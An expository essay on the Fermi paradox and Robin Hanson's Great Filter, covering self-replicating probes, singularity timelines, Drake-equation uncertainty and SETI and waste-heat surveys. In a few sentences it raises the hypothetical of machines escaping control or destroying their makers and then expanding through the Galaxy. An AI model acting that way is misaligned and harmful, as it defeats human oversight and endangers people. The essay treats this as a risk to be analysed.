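# The Great Filter and the urgency of a technological singularity

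## The Fermi paradox, the singularity and how they are connected

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that intelligent life should be common in the universe and the fact that nobody has observed any beyond Earth. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) attributes the expectation to a simple multiplication. Even if intelligent life rarely develops at any one site, there are so many sites that the total should be large. In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson saw a warning in this conflict. He argued that some part of the path from dead matter to a lasting civilisation that expands visibly through space must be extremely improbable. He called this improbability the Great Filter and asked how much of it humanity has already passed.

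A technological singularity is a rapid rise in machine intelligence to far above the human level, after which technology would advance much faster than it does now. It is relevant to the Fermi paradox because the best-known proposals for spreading from star to star use ships that carry intelligent machines.

### A large, old and silent universe

Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars. *Where Are They?* (Bostrom, 2008) puts the number in the observable universe at about 10^22, and many of those stars have planets.

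Many of these systems are far older than ours. The Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago, while the star Kepler-444, which has five known planets, all smaller than Earth, is 11 billion years old, give or take a billion. From cases like this, Kipping (2026) concludes in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* that rocky planets already existed when the universe was 2.8 billion years old. If evolution on a planet that old had run at Earth's pace, it would have produced a technological species about 6.5 billion years ago.

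Yet we have had no visitors, and radio telescopes have picked up no alien signals. The lack of signals is the weaker evidence of the two, since radio searches have covered only a small part of the spectrum and usually look at any one spot for only minutes. Hanson relies instead on the absence of large-scale engineering. Colonists with advanced technology would rearrange the places they occupied, for instance by surrounding stars with solar collectors or taking planets apart for material. But astronomers explain the solar system, the nearby stars and other galaxies very well by lifeless physical processes.

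### Where the paradox comes from

The physicist Enrico Fermi never published anything about the paradox named after him, but the three men who ate lunch with him one day at Los Alamos, probably in the summer of 1950, all remembered him unexpectedly asking where everybody was. Jones printed their letters in *Where Is Everybody?*, a 1985 Los Alamos report.

One of them, Herbert York, also remembered that Fermi worked through the probabilities of earthlike planets, life, humans and lasting high technology, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. York remembered less clearly how Fermi explained their absence, and advised Jones to discount this part. The explanations were that interstellar flight might be impossible, that nobody might ever judge it worth the effort, or that technological civilisations might not last long enough to achieve it. If York remembered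 correctly, the idea that civilisations at our stage tend to die young is as old as Fermi's question.

The modern argument dates from 1975, when Michael Hart reasoned that intelligent beings elsewhere in the Galaxy would eventually have colonised it and that, since they are not here, they do not exist. In 1980 Frank Tipler presented a version in which machines do the colonising, and he soon extended the conclusion to the entire universe. The phrase "Fermi paradox" seems to have first appeared in print in 1977, in a paper by David Stephenson that discussed Hart's argument.

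Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, traced this history and wants to retire the name. He thinks Fermi doubted interstellar travel but not the existence of aliens. He also objects to the word "paradox", because Hart's argument is a *reductio ad absurdum* (it assumes that aliens exist and derives something false) that depends on its assumptions about travel and colonisation. Gray is right about the logic but less convincing about Fermi, because he quotes York's letter only from the hazy part onwards and omits the calculation that visitors were overdue, which is half of the modern paradox.

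### Probes that copy themselves

Tipler's machines were self-replicating probes, also known as von Neumann probes after the mathematician John von Neumann, who developed the concept of a universal constructor. Bostrom describes such a probe as an uncrewed spacecraft controlled by an artificial intelligence. It lands on a planet, moon or asteroid, mines raw material and builds several copies of itself. It then launches the copies in different directions, and each repeats the process at its destination.

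The home civilisation has to supply only the first generation of probes. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) emphasises that every later probe draws its energy and materials from the system where its parent built it. If each probe produces one copy per stop, a single probe becomes more than 100 billion after 37 rounds, which is more than one for every star in the Galaxy. Travel time therefore soon replaces the number of probes as the constraint on expansion.

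The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take a million years to cross it. Allowing time for building at each stop, Bostrom estimates that colonising every planet in the Galaxy would take a couple of million years, or twenty million at one per cent of light speed. Older estimates range from about four million to 300 million years. All of these are short compared with the billions of years that evolution took to produce us, so a civilisation with even a modest head start should have finished long ago.

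Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, tested how much self-replication shortens exploration. They simulated a box of 200,000 stars and gave the probes a top powered speed of about 0.00003 times the speed of light, roughly that of Voyager 1. A single probe that flew under its own power to the nearest unvisited star each time needed around ten billion years to visit them all, while self-replicating probes needed five to ten million years. When the probes also gained speed by swinging past each star, a single probe needed about 100 million years and a replicating fleet needed about one million.

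Nicholson and Forgan conclude that such a fleet could explore the Galaxy fast enough that the Fermi paradox remains. But their model makes generous assumptions. Its probes build copies in flight without losing time, never make a copying error, and always have information on where every other probe is heading. The simulated region is also tiny compared with the Galaxy, a box under 200 light-years on a side. A ship that never exceeded Voyager's speed would need more than three billion years to cross the whole Galaxy, so the estimates of a few million years depend on much faster ships.

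Nobody has built a self-replicating probe. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) puts large ones within immediate human capacities, while Nicholson and Forgan place them in the coming centuries. The difference hardly matters for the paradox, because a few centuries are negligible compared with the billion-year lead another civilisation could have.

A more interesting objection is that sensible civilisations would refuse to build self-replicating probes. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that copying errors could make the probes multiply like a cancer, filling the Galaxy and perhaps destroying the life they were meant to find. Tipler had already argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can design safeguards in advance. Nicholson and Forgan find some of the replies to the mutation worry overstated, but they doubt that it would restrain every civilisation,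 and one civilisation's probes would be enough to fill the Galaxy.

### How far the silence reaches

Nothing travels faster than light, so a silent sky is evidence about only part of the universe. Our past light cone is the set of places and times from which light, or anything slower, could have reached us by now. Suppose a civilisation three billion light-years away began to expand two billion years ago. Our telescopes still show its galaxy as it was a billion years before the expansion started, so the silence is not evidence about whether that civilisation exists. Hanson infers only that no civilisation within our past light cone (as it stood a million years ago, to leave time for the changes to become visible) launched a thorough colonisation at near light speed.

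Slower expansion must start earlier or closer to have reached us by now. A wave of probes moving at a tenth of light speed takes ten billion years to cover a billion light-years, and longer if we account for the stretching of space. Even so, slow waves have had time to spread widely. Kipping built a deliberately simple model with three inputs: how often a galaxy launches a self-spreading wave, how fast the wave moves, and how early in cosmic history the first one could start. In this model, waves that move at a tenth of light speed and start no earlier than 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang would by now have overrun half the universe if launches were more common than roughly one per million galaxies.

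Kipping assumes the waves never stall or die out, though real ones might. He also leaves the launch rate open. His result is therefore a rough upper limit on how common such launches can have been, given that we still exist.

### Machines that design better machines

The idea of the singularity goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than humans could, and that machine could design a better one still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided, Good added in passing, that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.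 Today, an artificial intelligence much more capable than humans in almost every field is usually called a superintelligence.

Good's argument implies that machine intelligence would increase, but not how fast. Each round of improvement might be harder than the one before, in which case the intelligence explosion would be slow or would stop.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the name "singularity" to the point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress, and he emphasized how fast that progress would be. He compared the change to the rise of humans among animals. Natural selection tests solutions on living bodies over generations, while people can test them in their heads thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such tests much faster still would leave us as far behind as we left other animals. Developments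 that people had expected in a million years, if ever, might then arrive within a century.

Vinge noted that von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history, though von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge also thought the singularity could come through computer networks or improved human brains, whereas the debate about the Great Filter mostly concerns machines. He admitted that the singularity might never happen. If designing ever more complex hardware proved too hard to automate, computers would become very powerful and then stop improving.

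Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. As of October 2026, no machine meets I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, and people in the field disagree about how far existing AI systems can take over the research that improves them.

Good's condition about control points to the chief fear about the transition, that it could end in an existential catastrophe. Bostrom defines this as any outcome that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore qualify even if it killed no one, while a nuclear war that set humanity back a thousand years would not if people eventually recovered.

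### Hurry or wait?

Whether the silence is a sign of danger ahead depends on where the Great Filter lies. If it lies in the origin of life or another step our ancestors have already taken, the silence is no cause for alarm. If it lies between our present stage and spreading to other stars, almost every civilisation like ours has failed, and Bostrom sees no reason to think that we would be luckier than the rest.

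The other question is whether a civilisation in danger should hurry towards a singularity or take its time. Good and Vinge already leaned different ways. Good opens his abstract with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge thought the event was close and impossible to prevent, and admitted that he would sometimes feel more comfortable watching it from a thousand years away instead of twenty. By hurrying, a civilisation spends less time exposed to its other dangers and loses less of what the universe has to offer, but it also has less time to learn how to build such a machine safely.

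The two questions are connected because a civilisation will probably go through a singularity before it spreads to other stars. Tipler's probe needed intelligence comparable to a human's. Hanson expected that small, self-reproducing machine intelligences capable of interstellar travel might be possible within a few centuries. Vinge thought that even an empire confined to the planets of one solar system would come after the human era. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that a civilisation must first survive long enough to develop a self-running machine industry in space, but adds that what follows may be hard to see from a distance. If these views are right, most expanding civilisations, meaning those that spread from star to star and visibly change what they occupy, will have gone through a singularity first.

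The silence is also evidence about how often singularities succeed. Suppose that N civilisations reached our stage in our past light cone, early enough for us to see the results, and that each had the same independent chance p of surviving a singularity and expanding. The probability of an empty sky is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−Np) when p is small. This probability is about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand civilisations with a one per cent chance each, but one half for a single civilisation with an even chance.

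So the product of N and p is probably small. That could be because hardly any civilisations reached our stage or because hardly any get beyond it, and the sky would look the same in both cases. The probability p covers expansion by anyone or anything, so machines that destroyed their makers and then filled the Galaxy would count towards it as much as machines that served them well.

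## How Hanson gets from an empty sky to a Great Filter

Hanson posted the first version of his essay in 1996 and finished revising it in September 1998. Hart and Tipler had already concluded from the silence that other civilisations do not exist. Hanson asked what their absence implies about the prospects of the one civilisation we know, our own. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Life spreads into every niche it can reach.
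2. Once travel between the stars is possible, at least some descendants of a civilisation like ours will therefore expand.
3. Their expansion would last, and it would visibly change the places they occupied.
4. We see no such changes on Earth, in the solar system, among the nearby stars or in other galaxies.
5. So the path from dead matter to an expanding civilisation is extremely improbable.

### Why life should spread

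Hanson supports his opening premise with the history of life on Earth. Plants, animals and people have repeatedly moved into newly opened territory. When imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, Europeans and others eventually filled the gap. He explains this pattern by natural selection. If just a few individuals of one species try an empty niche and succeed, their offspring will fill it, even if all other life is uninterested.

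Hanson expects our descendants to spread into space even if most of them prefer to stay at home, provided their society stays competitive enough for minorities to act on their own views. Even people absorbed in virtual reality would want matter and energy for more and better computers, and would want to spread out so that a local disaster could not kill them all. Bostrom adds that a civilisation with no wish to expand could later change its mind, and that a delay of a hundred or even fifty thousand years would be too short to matter.

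Hanson also claims that if the population kept growing at historic rates, which he puts at above 0.001 per cent a year, it would exceed the physical limits on computation in the observable universe within a million years. The figure is too low for the claim, since growth at 0.001 per cent a year multiplies a population by only about 22,000 in a million years. At 0.1 per cent, which is still well below the rates of the past century, the multiplier has more than 400 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Some limit would therefore stop growth at that rate long before the million years were up.

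An expansion would last once it had spread too far for any single disaster, such as a supernova, to end it, because neighbours could resettle a colony that died. Hanson argues that we would notice the colonists' engineering even if they did not try to be seen, unless the most useful arrangements always happened to look natural. Even a small amount of nuclear waste dropped into a star would alter its spectrum. Colonists might leave a few systems untouched as nature reserves, but our Galaxy looks much like its neighbours, so the reserves would have to include other galaxies.

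The conclusion is awkward because it conflicts with plausible accounts from both biologists and technological optimists. Biologists describe how each stage of evolution followed from the one before, and the optimists describe how a civilisation like ours would reach the stars. Hanson puts our chance of reaching them within a million years at more than one in a thousand. Together, these accounts predict that we would see alien engineering throughout the sky, so at least one of them must be wrong.

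### The nine steps

To help find the mistake, Hanson lists the stages on the way from dead matter to expansion:

1. The right star system, including organic molecules
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life, such as bacteria
4. Complex single-celled life, which includes cells with a nucleus
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multi-celled life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
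8. Where we are now
9. A colonisation explosion

He calls this list a best guess and does not claim it is complete. Because "where we are now" is a position rather than a transition, the list covers the whole future in one step, from there to the colonisation explosion. An early filter is a Great Filter that lies mostly in steps life on Earth has already passed, and a late filter lies mostly between our present stage and expansion through space.

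*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) still uses Hanson's list of nine steps and treats each as a place where progress may stall. Hanson wrote that one or more steps must be very improbable. Several moderately improbable steps would leave the sky as empty as one extremely improbable step would. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) instead reads his argument as pointing to a single barrier.

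Evolution branches, so there could be many routes to an expanding civilisation besides our own sequence of nine steps. Those other routes make the puzzle worse, because an empty sky means that all the routes together hardly ever succeed. *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* (Aldous, 2012) also argues mathematically that branching histories are not a valid objection to probability models of how intelligence emerged.

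The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver has a more basic objection. He doubts that "life at our level" includes anyone besides us, because human-like intelligence arose in only one species. Hanson replies in his blog post *Our Level in the Great Filter* (2022) by defining the level through achievements, such as mastering both nuclear power and spaceflight. The definition must include the Earth today, almost every expanding civilisation must have met it at some time, and few civilisations should die out while meeting it. It does not require evolution to tend towards creatures like us. And if Lineweaver is right that we should expect nothing like us elsewhere, most of the filter is already behind us.

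### How large the filter must be

In a technical appendix, Hanson turns the silence into a number. Let F(t) be the chance, per unit of space, that a region has given rise to an expanding civilisation by time t after the Big Bang. From a distance of r light-years, only expansions that began at least r years ago can have reached us. All the regions at that distance form a spherical shell with an area of 4πr². Adding up the shells gives the number of expansions that we should expect to have reached us:

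expected number = ∫ 4πr² F(T − r) dr, from r = 0 to r = T

T is the age of the universe minus a million years. The formula assumes that matter is spread evenly, which is accurate at this scale, and that regions succeed or fail independently.

No expansion has reached us. If the expected number of expansions reaching us were one, the probability of an empty sky would be 37 per cent. It would be 5 per cent if the expected number were three, and less than 1 in 20,000 if it were ten. So the integral cannot be much greater than one.

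To get a chance per star, Hanson supposes that expansions start at a constant rate through cosmic history. The integral then equals a quarter of the number of stars in the visible universe, multiplied by each star's chance of having started an expansion by now. The quarter appears because we see distant stars as they were long ago, when they had had less time to start one. With about 10^22 stars, the chance per star is at most on the order of 10^-22. Hanson gives the number of stars as a billion trillion in his main text, ten times fewer, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

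A filter this large is hard to explain. If life arises only once per galaxy of 100 billion stars, the chance per star is 10^-11, which accounts for only eleven of the twenty-two powers of ten. Life would still have arisen in about 100 billion galaxies, and we would still need to explain why nobody from any of them has arrived.

### Eleven factors of a hundred

Hanson suggests one way to fill the gap. From the spacing of major changes in the fossil record, he estimates that life on Earth passed about nine hard steps, which are evolutionary steps expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable. These overlap with the stages in his list but don't match them exactly. He adds two conditions that do not depend on repeated trials. The right sort of planet must form around the right sort of star, and a civilisation at our stage must neither destroy itself soon nor permanently ban colonisation.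 If each of these eleven hurdles reduces the chance by a factor of 100 on average, the combined chance is (1/100)^11, or 10^-22.

In *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) calculate how slow a biological step must be to contribute a factor of 100 to the filter. In Hanson's account, the hard steps on Earth took roughly 0.3 billion years each. A step that would ordinarily take 30 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, has about a one per cent chance of happening within 0.3 billion years.

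The multiplication is rough because the nine steps can divide the available time in any proportions. If they share three billion years, their joint chance is about 3 × 10^-15, not 10^-18. To bring it down to 10^-22, each step would need an expected time of about 70 billion years. This barely weakens the proposal, which was only that a series of very slow steps could add up to the whole filter. The filter also doesn't have to be spread evenly, since one step with a chance of 10^-22 and ten near-certain ones would leave the sky just as empty.

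*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) disputes the idea of hard steps and argues that the Great Filter depends on it. Hanson's split into eleven factors does depend on hard steps. But the limit of 10^-22 comes from the number of stars and the absence of visible expansion, so it would hold even if there were no hard steps.

Hanson's figure of one per cent for our own future is an assumption. The silence limits the product of the eleven factors but doesn't fix the value of any one of them, so he could as easily have given the last step a probability of one, or of one in a billion. He calls the question of how hard this step really is the ominous one behind his analysis, and thinks that the larger the remaining filter is, the more careful we should be.

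### Easy past, hard future

The silence limits the product of N, the number of civilisations that have reached our stage, and p, the chance that each goes on to expand visibly. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, in effect split N into two factors: the number of planets that could support life, perhaps around 10^22, and the chance that such a planet produces a civilisation at our stage. They take the product of these two factors and p to be at most on the order of one.

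The easier it was to reach our stage, therefore, the harder it must be to get beyond it:

| Chance that a planet reaches our stage | Civilisations that have reached it | Rough upper limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-22 | 1 | close to 1 |
| 10^-20 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 10^-16 | 1 million | 1 in a million |
| 10^-11 | 100 billion (one per galaxy) | 1 in 100 billion |

Hanson's even split corresponds to the row with 100 civilisations, since it puts ten factors of a hundred behind us and one ahead.

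This is why he regards most evidence of alien life as bad news. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* adds that the news is worse if the aliens are closer to our own stage, because more of the path then looks easy. Hanson's post *Seeing ANYTHING Other Than Huge-Civ Is Bad News* (2021) extends the point to civilisations that are more advanced than ours but have not visibly expanded. He argues that the total filter would be as large as before, but more of it would lie beyond their level and so ahead of us. He was replying to a Vox article which suggested that alien visitors would be a hopeful sign, since they would have survived the dangers we still face. In his view, only a huge, visible civilisation would be good news, because it would show that the total filter was smaller than we thought.

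Conversely, if p is not tiny, civilisations at our stage must be rare, as Hanson argued in a 2022 letter replying to Lineweaver. He gives the Earth at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a huge, visible civilisation within the next ten million years. If that chance is typical of civilisations at our stage, the table allows about a million of them in the visible universe, or one for every 100,000 galaxies. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) get a less demanding figure from a model of how expanding civilisations fill space. They find that the chance of a quiet civilisation becoming an expanding one must be below about 1 in 10,000 for us to expect that even one other quiet civilisation was ever active in our Galaxy.

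### A thousand civilisations and no successes

Suppose we somehow knew that N civilisations had reached our stage, early enough for us to see the results, and that none had expanded. To estimate our own chance, we need a prior, which is a set of probabilities assigned before looking at the evidence. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If we weight each value of p by (1 − p)^N, the probability of an empty sky, and take the average, the expected pass rate is

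∫ p(1 − p)^N dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. With no civilisations on record, the expected pass rate is one half. Ten failures reduce it to 1/12, or about 8 per cent, and a thousand reduce it to 1/1,002, or about 0.1 per cent.

The answer depends heavily on the prior. Verendel and Häggström warn that a uniform prior is not neutral, because it gives almost no weight to extremely small chances. They also try a log-uniform prior, which treats every power of ten between 10^-100 and 1 as equally likely. With that prior, the same thousand failures give an expected pass rate of about 4.5 in a million, more than 200 times lower than under the uniform prior.

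They then test whether finding alien life would be bad news. They divide the path into three stages: from a lifeless planet to something like amoebas, from amoebas to a civilisation like ours, and from there to a civilisation visible across the universe. When they treat the chances of passing these stages as independent, finding primitive life on another planet lowers the expected chance of passing the final stage under both the uniform and the log-uniform prior, as Hanson would predict.

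But a universe might favor complexity at every level or at none. Verendel and Häggström model this by setting the three chances equal, and the same discovery then raises the expected chance of passing the final stage. They consider this prior too extreme, but they show that a less rigid version, which gives some probability to every combination of chances, leads to the same result. So an easy past is bad news only if we don't also take it as a sign that the later stages are easy.

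The N-civilisations calculation also leaves out selection effects, the ways our existence limits what we can observe. If another civilisation had expanded through our region early enough, humans would probably never have evolved. So we could only have found ourselves in a place nobody had yet overrun, which makes the record of failures weaker evidence than a thousand failed laboratory trials.

### Why one exception is enough

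Before Hanson, several scientists had explained the silence by civilisations' choices. Sagan and Newman thought that a civilisation either destroys itself with nuclear weapons or loses its territorial and aggressive habits. Michael Papagiannis expected that only civilisations that replaced material growth with non-material goals would survive. Hanson accepts that some civilisations may develop this way, but such choices explain much of the filter only if nearly every civilisation makes them. With a million civilisations at our stage, each would need a 99.99993 per cent chance of staying at home for there to be an even chance of an empty sky.

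Civilisations also contain factions, any of which might leave at some point over millions of years. Bostrom compares expansion to a fire that needs only one match to start.

Hanson also doubts the proposed mechanism. He knows of no correlation between colonising and fighting, except that groups tend to do more of both while they are powerful. Even if a crisis did eliminate the colonisers, selection would bring them back as long as people could still differ. He thinks only global control over reproduction could prevent this, which would require at least a strong world government that regulated child-bearing, local economic growth and even the spread of ideas.

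If travel faster than light were possible, one civilisation's preference could explain the empty sky. The first civilisation to expand might happen to value an untouched universe and impose this preference on all latecomers. Hanson considers this unlikely but minimally plausible. Without such travel, a large majority of civilisations would have to reach the same preference independently and then restrain the rest. Even one dissenter could reveal the arrangement, because a single star's energy might power a signal detectable across the whole universe.

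Disasters would also have to be nearly universal. Hanson thinks it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage escapes disasters such as massive nuclear war or ecological collapse. Even that survival rate would explain only six of the twenty-two powers of ten.

### The doomsday argument

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott and the philosopher John Leslie gave a similar warning in the 1990s, but based it on our position in human history. Their reasoning is known as the doomsday argument. If you are equally likely to be any of the humans who will ever live, there is a 95 per cent chance that you are not among the first 5 per cent. In that case, the total number of humans who will ever live is less than twenty times the number who have lived so far. All else being equal, we should not expect the future to contain many more people than the past.

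Seeing alien engineering throughout the sky would remove Hanson's reason for worry, but it would not refute the doomsday argument, which needs no astronomy. Hanson thinks that the strength of the doomsday argument depends much more on auxiliary assumptions than his conclusion that the Great Filter is very large does. He is right about the size of the filter, but to infer our own chances from it, he too needs disputable assumptions about how hard the past steps were and how our existence affects the evidence.

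The doomsday argument implies a limit on the number of future people, while a late filter limits only expansion. If humanity lived on Earth for another billion years under a permanent ban on colonisation, it would count as a failure in Hanson's sense, even though far more people might live in that time than have lived so far.

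## Reasons to doubt that the silence needs a filter

Hanson's puzzle is that the sky looks natural when it should be full of engineering. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that there was never good reason to expect a full sky. Other critics attack Hanson's premises. They doubt that astronomers have searched well enough to call the sky empty, or that civilisations would want to expand or be able to.

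### What a best guess hides

The prediction usually comes from the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake proposed as a rough way to count the civilisations in our Galaxy that we could detect:

number of detectable civilisations = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. Life arises on a fraction f_l of the habitable planets, and intelligence arises on a fraction f_i of those with life. We could detect a fraction f_c of the resulting civilisations, and each remains detectable for L years.

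People normally multiply one best guess for each of the seven factors in the Drake equation, as if the guesses were exact measurements. Published estimates range from 0.0003 to 100 million civilisations, and 64 per cent are above 100.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord use an invented example to show how large an error this causes. Suppose that nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises at a star. We know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the best guess for the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations. The probability that it contains none is e^-100, or 3.7 × 10^-44, so an empty galaxy would be deeply puzzling.

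If a computer draws each factor at random from its range, multiplies the nine results, and repeats this many times, the galaxy comes out empty in 21.45 per cent of runs. The average is still 100 civilisations, but a minority of runs with high values supplies most of it, and half of all runs give an expected number below about nine. If just four of the nine factors are 0.03 and the rest stay at 0.1, the expected number falls from 100 to 0.8.

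### The probability that we are alone

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord then apply the same method to the real equation, in two ways. In the first, they draw each factor from the values other researchers have published for it. The median result is 100 civilisations in the Galaxy, so the field is optimistic overall. Even so, 30 per cent of results are below one civilisation, and 10 per cent are so low that we would probably be alone in the observable universe.

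In the second, they use their own judgement of how uncertain each factor is. Most factors span between one and three powers of ten, and L spans eight. The origin of life is far more uncertain. Its probability depends on how much suitable material a young planet has, how long that material lasts, and how often the right reaction happens in a given volume. Life may have needed thin films of chemicals over warm rock, which could reduce the volume by ten or more powers of ten. The reaction rate is even more uncertain, because the chance of assembling a working molecule at random falls exponentially with its size. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord represent this uncertainty with a bell curve over powers of ten, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten.

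This gives a 52 per cent probability that we are alone in the Galaxy and 38 per cent that we are alone in the observable universe, before anyone looks at the sky. Different kinds of silence then raise these figures by very different amounts:

| Evidence | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
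| No civilisation within about 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has ever settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

This result depends almost entirely on the width of the probability curve for how often life arises. If life arose on fewer than one in 10^22 habitable planets, we could easily be its only instance in the observable universe. The curve has a standard deviation of fifty powers of ten, which puts that rate less than half a standard deviation below the centre, so rates that low have a probability of about one third. Moving the centre up by ten powers of ten hardly matters, and setting every other factor to its most optimistic published value still leaves a 32 per cent probability that the observable universe is otherwise empty. But if the standard deviation were five powers of ten, the probability of such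 a rare origin would drop to about five in a million. The result is therefore no stronger than the claim that our uncertainty about the origin of life is this large. That claim is plausible, since nobody has observed life arising or knows the path it took.

The physicist Max Tegmark reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. He treated every power of ten as an equally likely distance to the nearest civilisation. Only six powers of ten separate the radius of our Galaxy from that of the observable universe, and many more lie beyond that. If the nearest civilisation is outside our Galaxy, it is therefore more likely to be beyond the observable universe than within it.

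### An unsurprising filter is still a filter

If Sandberg, Drexler and Ord are right, the silence should not have surprised anyone, and we don't need a force that destroys or hides every civilisation to explain it. Their argument makes the Great Filter seem ordinary, but there is still one if we are alone among 10^22 stars.

The silence does bear on where the filter lies. When evidence lowers our estimate of a product, our estimates of the factors we knew least about fall the most, because their ranges already included very small values. In the calculations behind the table, the silence cuts the median estimate of f_l by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but cuts that of L by a factor of two at most. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord infer that the improbable step is probably in our past, and that the silence is very weak evidence that we will soon die out.

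This conclusion depends largely on their choice of ranges. They never let f_c fall below one in a hundred, nor L below a hundred years, which rules out a late filter of 10^-20 before the silence is considered. They acknowledge that the conclusion would change if f_c were radically uncertain, or if the uncertainty about past steps covered less than about seven powers of ten. A defender of the late filter can reply that nobody has seen what becomes of civilisations like ours, so our uncertainty about the future should be broad too. I think it is still reasonable, up to a point, to use a narrower range for future steps than for past ones. There is a specific chemical reason why the origin of life could be rarer than one in 10^20, while a survival rate that low would require some danger that practically no civilisation escapes.

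### A hot tub from the ocean

Hanson's argument also needs the sky to be empty, not merely unexamined, and for radio signals this is far from established. In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) measured how much of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) astronomers had completed. They described the possible signals as a space with eight dimensions, three for the transmitter's position and one each for signal strength, frequency, bandwidth, repetition rate and polarisation. They limited this space by requiring, for example, that the transmitter appear at least as powerful as the planetary radar at Arecibo and lie within about 33,000 light-years.

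The searches they counted had together covered about 6 × 10^-18 of this space. If the whole space were the Earth's oceans, astronomers would have examined some 8,000 litres, enough to fill a large hot tub. The fraction depends on where one sets the boundaries of the space. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) cites an older estimate by Jill Tarter and colleagues of between 5 × 10^-26 and 1.5 × 10^-18, depending on how long transmitters last. Progress is slow by any of these measures. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) projects that its full campaign with the Allen Telescope Array will cover between 5 × 10^-21 and 3 × 10^-20.

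A careful search that finds nothing can still exclude very little. The Breakthrough Listen project observed 692 stars without finding a signal. Wright and colleagues calculate that this result is compatible with one-megawatt beacons scattered through space about a light-year apart, all broadcasting constantly in every direction.

A signal could also have arrived without anyone recognising it. The most famous candidate, the "Wow!" signal, never reappeared. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) reports a recent proposal that a flare from a magnetar (a highly magnetised dead star) briefly lit up hydrogen gas. However, an intermittent transmitter would also explain why later searches found nothing. *Undetected past contacts with technological species* (2026) concludes that the lack of detections puts a limit on how common detectable emissions can be, but not directly on how many civilisations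 exist.

These points are a good reply to anyone who infers from the lack of radio signals that nobody is out there. They do little to weaken Hanson's argument, which relies mainly on the absence of visible engineering, because in the table above, checking nearby stars for signals changes the probabilities by only a few percentage points, while the absence of settlers changes them drastically.

### Looking for waste heat

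Large-scale engineering should be hard to hide, because energy doesn't disappear when somebody uses it. A civilisation that collects starlight must eventually release the same amount of energy. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) argues that most of it would leave as mid-infrared radiation, the glow of objects at around room temperature.

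In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) looked for this glow in about 100,000 galaxies that NASA's infrared telescope WISE had mapped. They found no galaxy where a civilisation could be turning more than 85 per cent of the starlight into waste heat. Only 50 were bright enough in the infrared to be consistent with a share above 50 per cent. Dust that absorbs starlight can produce the same glow, and one of the 50, Arp 220, is a well-known pair of merging galaxies full of dust.

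The result is real, but Wright and colleagues call it a necessary first step, because the threshold of 85 per cent of a galaxy's light is close to the most that any civilisation could use. A civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's light could easily be mistaken for dust, except in the elliptical galaxies with the least dust. The survey also covered only about one in a million galaxies in the observable universe.

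However, Hanson's limit of 10^-22 doesn't depend on such surveys, because it concerns expansions that should have reached us. The most important evidence is therefore in our own solar system, where nobody has dismantled Jupiter or turned the asteroid belt into a ring of solar collectors.

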